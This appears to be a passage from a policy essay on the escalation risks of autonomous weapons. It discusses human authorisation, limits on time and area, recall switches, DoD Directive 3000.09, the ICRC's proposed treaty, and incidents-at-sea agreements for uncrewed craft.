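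If the machine only applies the rule, the person who wrote the rule has the corporal's influence over events. Unlike Krulak's corporal, who has seconds to decide, that person has months, lawyers and a staff, but has to imagine the situation instead of seeing it. Davutoğlu was in this position when he extended Turkey's rules to aircraft of every nationality. An automatic battery programmed with his directive would also have fired at the Su-24, though a pilot may have been free to let a brief violation pass. The mistake was in the rule, so better target recognition would not have helped.

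Several people may share authorship of a shootdown. The Patriot's engineers, its testers and the commanders who sent it to Iraq all contributed, but none of them chose to shoot down a Tornado. The officer who activates the weapon is often best able to prevent such a mistake, because that officer can compare the old rule with the present situation.

Writers disagree about how senior that officer should be. Hilliker wanted to keep the authorisation at the operational or strategic level. Deveraux warns that reserving it for the defence secretary or a theatre commander would turn "a tactical tool into a strategic weapon". Deveraux would let brigades or even battalions release the less controversial types. But whether a shot has strategic effects depends on what it hits, regardless of who approved it. A battalion commander who activated an automatic battery on a tense border would be a strategic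 corporal in Krulak's sense, though one with more time to think than Krulak's corporal has.

Most of Deveraux's examples are wartime missions, such as hunting for enemy artillery or command posts, when the crisis has already happened and waiting for a minister's approval could get people killed. Senior officials could hold the authority to fire in peacetime and delegate it once fighting starts. Deveraux suggests that the Pentagon could restrict autonomous weapons where a mistaken strike might have strategic implications, but he prefers to let planners judge most missions case by case. His proposed checklist covers flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. It could also list political events, such as a summit or a ceasefire, that should end the permission to fire.

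### Limits written into the rule

Limits on area and time are the simplest protection because they reduce the number of contacts. If a commander activates the software from the earlier example for a few hours over one valley, and it assesses 100 contacts instead of 10,000, the chance of a wrongful engagement falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. The commander can also consider more of what might fly through the valley in those hours. Neither limit protects much against spoofing, since an enemy who knows where the weapon is active can stage the false signal there.

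A time limit also helps with weapons that keep fighting after a ceasefire. Leys proposes an "auto-off" that returns a weapon to a defensive setting if nobody confirms within, say, 72 hours that the war is continuing. His imaginary submarine would have stopped hunting well before the ceasefire. An enemy could exploit the timer by jamming communications for three days, just as it could exploit lapsing instructions to Iran's provinces. This would do less harm in the submarine's case, because the submarine could still defend itself and no provincial population would be relying on it.

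Recall works faster, provided the signal arrives. Leys suggests a switch that signals only whether a war is on, which needs so little data that very low frequency radio could carry it even after the satellites were lost. These signals reach only a few tens of metres into seawater, so a deep submarine would have to come up regularly to receive them. The weapon would also have to reject false orders, and a strict test can block a true one. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant in the Philippines, dismissed leaflets announcing the end of the Second World War as a trick. He kept fighting until 1974, when his former commander came in person to relieve him.

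Separate rules by nationality address the political consequences of hitting the right kind of target. In Staff Colonel Durmuş's account, Turkey had such rules in 2015, and only the air force commander could approve a shot at a Russian jet. A machine can apply these rules only if it can identify an aircraft's nationality, and both Russia and Syria flew the Su-24. A cautious program would weight the harm from a crisis by the probability of each nationality. If that harm is 12 for a Russian jet and zero for a Syrian one, an even chance of either gives an expected harm of 6. With *C* still at 36 and *L* at 9, the required certainty rises from 80 per cent to (36 + 6)/(36 + 9), or 93 per cent. It would be simpler to send every contact of uncertain nationality to a person, which in Turkey's case would have meant telephoning during the five minutes of warnings.

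Leys also wants autonomous weapons to have an "orange box", named after the colour of aircraft flight recorders. The weapon would transmit its data and reasons to a friendly system before it fired. If the Harpy had done this, investigators could have seen that there was a radar on the school. The record would help a government understand its own mistake, but a rival might not believe it. Turkey's recording of its warnings to the Su-24 did not persuade Russia.

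### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, includes several of these protections. As Deveraux quotes it, weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must also complete engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must stop or request further instructions from a person. Developers must test them in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy and make them auditable and explainable to the relevant staff. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the original 2012 version listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among possible causes of failure.

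The directive does not ban any particular type of weapon, an official told Breaking Defense when the revised version came out. Some autonomous weapons need approval from several senior officials before development and again before fielding. Others are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attack, and supervised weapons that protect deployed drones from objects such as missiles and aircraft. Leys's rule would require drones to accept the first hit, so this last exemption covers the same situation in which he would forbid firing.

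*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that once a weapon is in service, its users must follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. Deveraux complains that the directive gives them little further guidance and uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times. The most important decisions in a crisis, such as whether a battery may fire at a Russian jet in a given week, therefore depend on rules of engagement that the public cannot read.

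The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. That definition fits the downing of the Tornado, which nobody meant to hit, but it fits the Su-24 poorly because Turkey's rule was meant to cover military aircraft crossing from Syria, and the jet was one. A weapon could therefore satisfy the directive's main safety aim and still start a crisis by hitting its intended target. Leys criticized the 2012 version for not considering how these weapons might start a war.

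As of March 2026, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In a memorandum on 5 June, the president told the defence secretary to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the definition of an autonomous weapon cover the whole chain of software that finds, selects and attacks a target. This would include software that recommends targets to a person, as the Patriot's did before an operator approved the shot. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update.

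A yearly review may be frequent enough to keep up with the technology, but the political consequences of a shot can change in a day. Somebody would still have to revise the firing conditions during a crisis, and may soon have to do so for many more weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Pentagon was pressing ahead with a separate command for autonomous warfare, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it.

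### What the ICRC wants

In the 2026 version of its position paper, the ICRC calls for a binding treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. All other autonomous weapons would face limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and could operate only where there were no civilians. A person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time.

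The ICRC reasons that a commander who cannot know which target the weapon will strike must judge beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful. The commander can do this only if there are few possible strikes.

The ICRC's proposed limits would protect airliners most. Under them, an automatic weapon could not lawfully operate beside a busy airport such as Bandar Abbas or Tehran, where the crews who shot down flights 655 and 752 mistook civil traffic for a threat. The limits would do much less to protect military aircraft such as the U-2, the Su-24 and the Global Hawk, which were shot down where few civilians were at risk. The ICRC mentions the danger of escalation, but its proposals come from the law that governs conduct during armed conflict, which usually does not yet apply when a border crisis begins.

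### Encounters between uncrewed craft

Navies already have rules for meeting each other without fighting. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after years of collisions and mock attacks. It requires ships to keep clear of each other's formations and signal their intentions, and forbids simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. The two navies also agreed to meet every year to review complaints.

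The agreement defines a ship as having a crew under naval discipline and an aircraft as "manned", so the American MQ-9 drone that collided with a Russian fighter over the Black Sea in 2023 was outside the definition. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea also requires a warship to have a crew, so the status of an uncrewed one is open to argument. In December 2016 China seized a US Navy underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it a few days later. Leys contrasts the muted American reaction with the outcry when Iran detained ten US sailors in January 2016. Such mild reactions may be one reason governments have been slow to fill this gap in the rules.

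Extending the old rules to uncrewed craft would be fairly easy on paper. In 2021 the political scientist Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, and the players in the CNAS and Hoover game reached a similar conclusion. Such an agreement should regulate behaviour the other side can observe, like how close a drone comes and whether its fire-control radar is on. A ban on pointing these radars at the other side's craft would have broken the loop between the drone and the battery described earlier.

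States could also require uncrewed craft to broadcast that they have no crew and give a frequency for reaching their operators. This would make misunderstandings less likely but also tell a rival which craft it could destroy without killing anyone.

In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A telephone call would be too slow to stop two machines that start shooting within 100 seconds. It could help in the hours afterwards, when most governments in the earlier cases were still deciding how to respond. If a faulty Chinese battery had destroyed an American drone, Beijing could explain the fault, send its data and switch off the other batteries with the same software. This would work only if the channel covered military incidents and someone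 answered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.
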